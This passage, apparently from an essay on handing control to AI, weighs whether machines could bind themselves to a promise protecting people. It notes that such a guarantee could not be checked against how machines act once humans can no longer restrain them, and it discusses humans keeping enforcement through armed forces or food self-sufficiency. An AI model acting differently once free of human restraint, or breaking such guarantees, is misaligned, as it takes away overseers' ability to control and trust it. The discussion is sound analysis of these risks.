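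Trammell and Patel raise the possibility that AI could bind itself to a promise more firmly than people can, which might give people a guarantee that no later machine could break. But people would have to check the guarantee before handing over control, without ever having seen how the machines act when humans can't restrain them. Sparrow's worry about locking in mistakes would also apply to the wording of the promise.

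People would be most reliably protected if they kept some means of enforcement, such as armed forces that answered to voters or enough farms and skills to feed themselves. But people who could force the machines or their owners to keep supporting them would still have a good deal of control. Their arrangement would be closer to the ten-year lease than to a permanent sale, and they would have to spend time and money maintaining abilities that the machines had made unnecessary.
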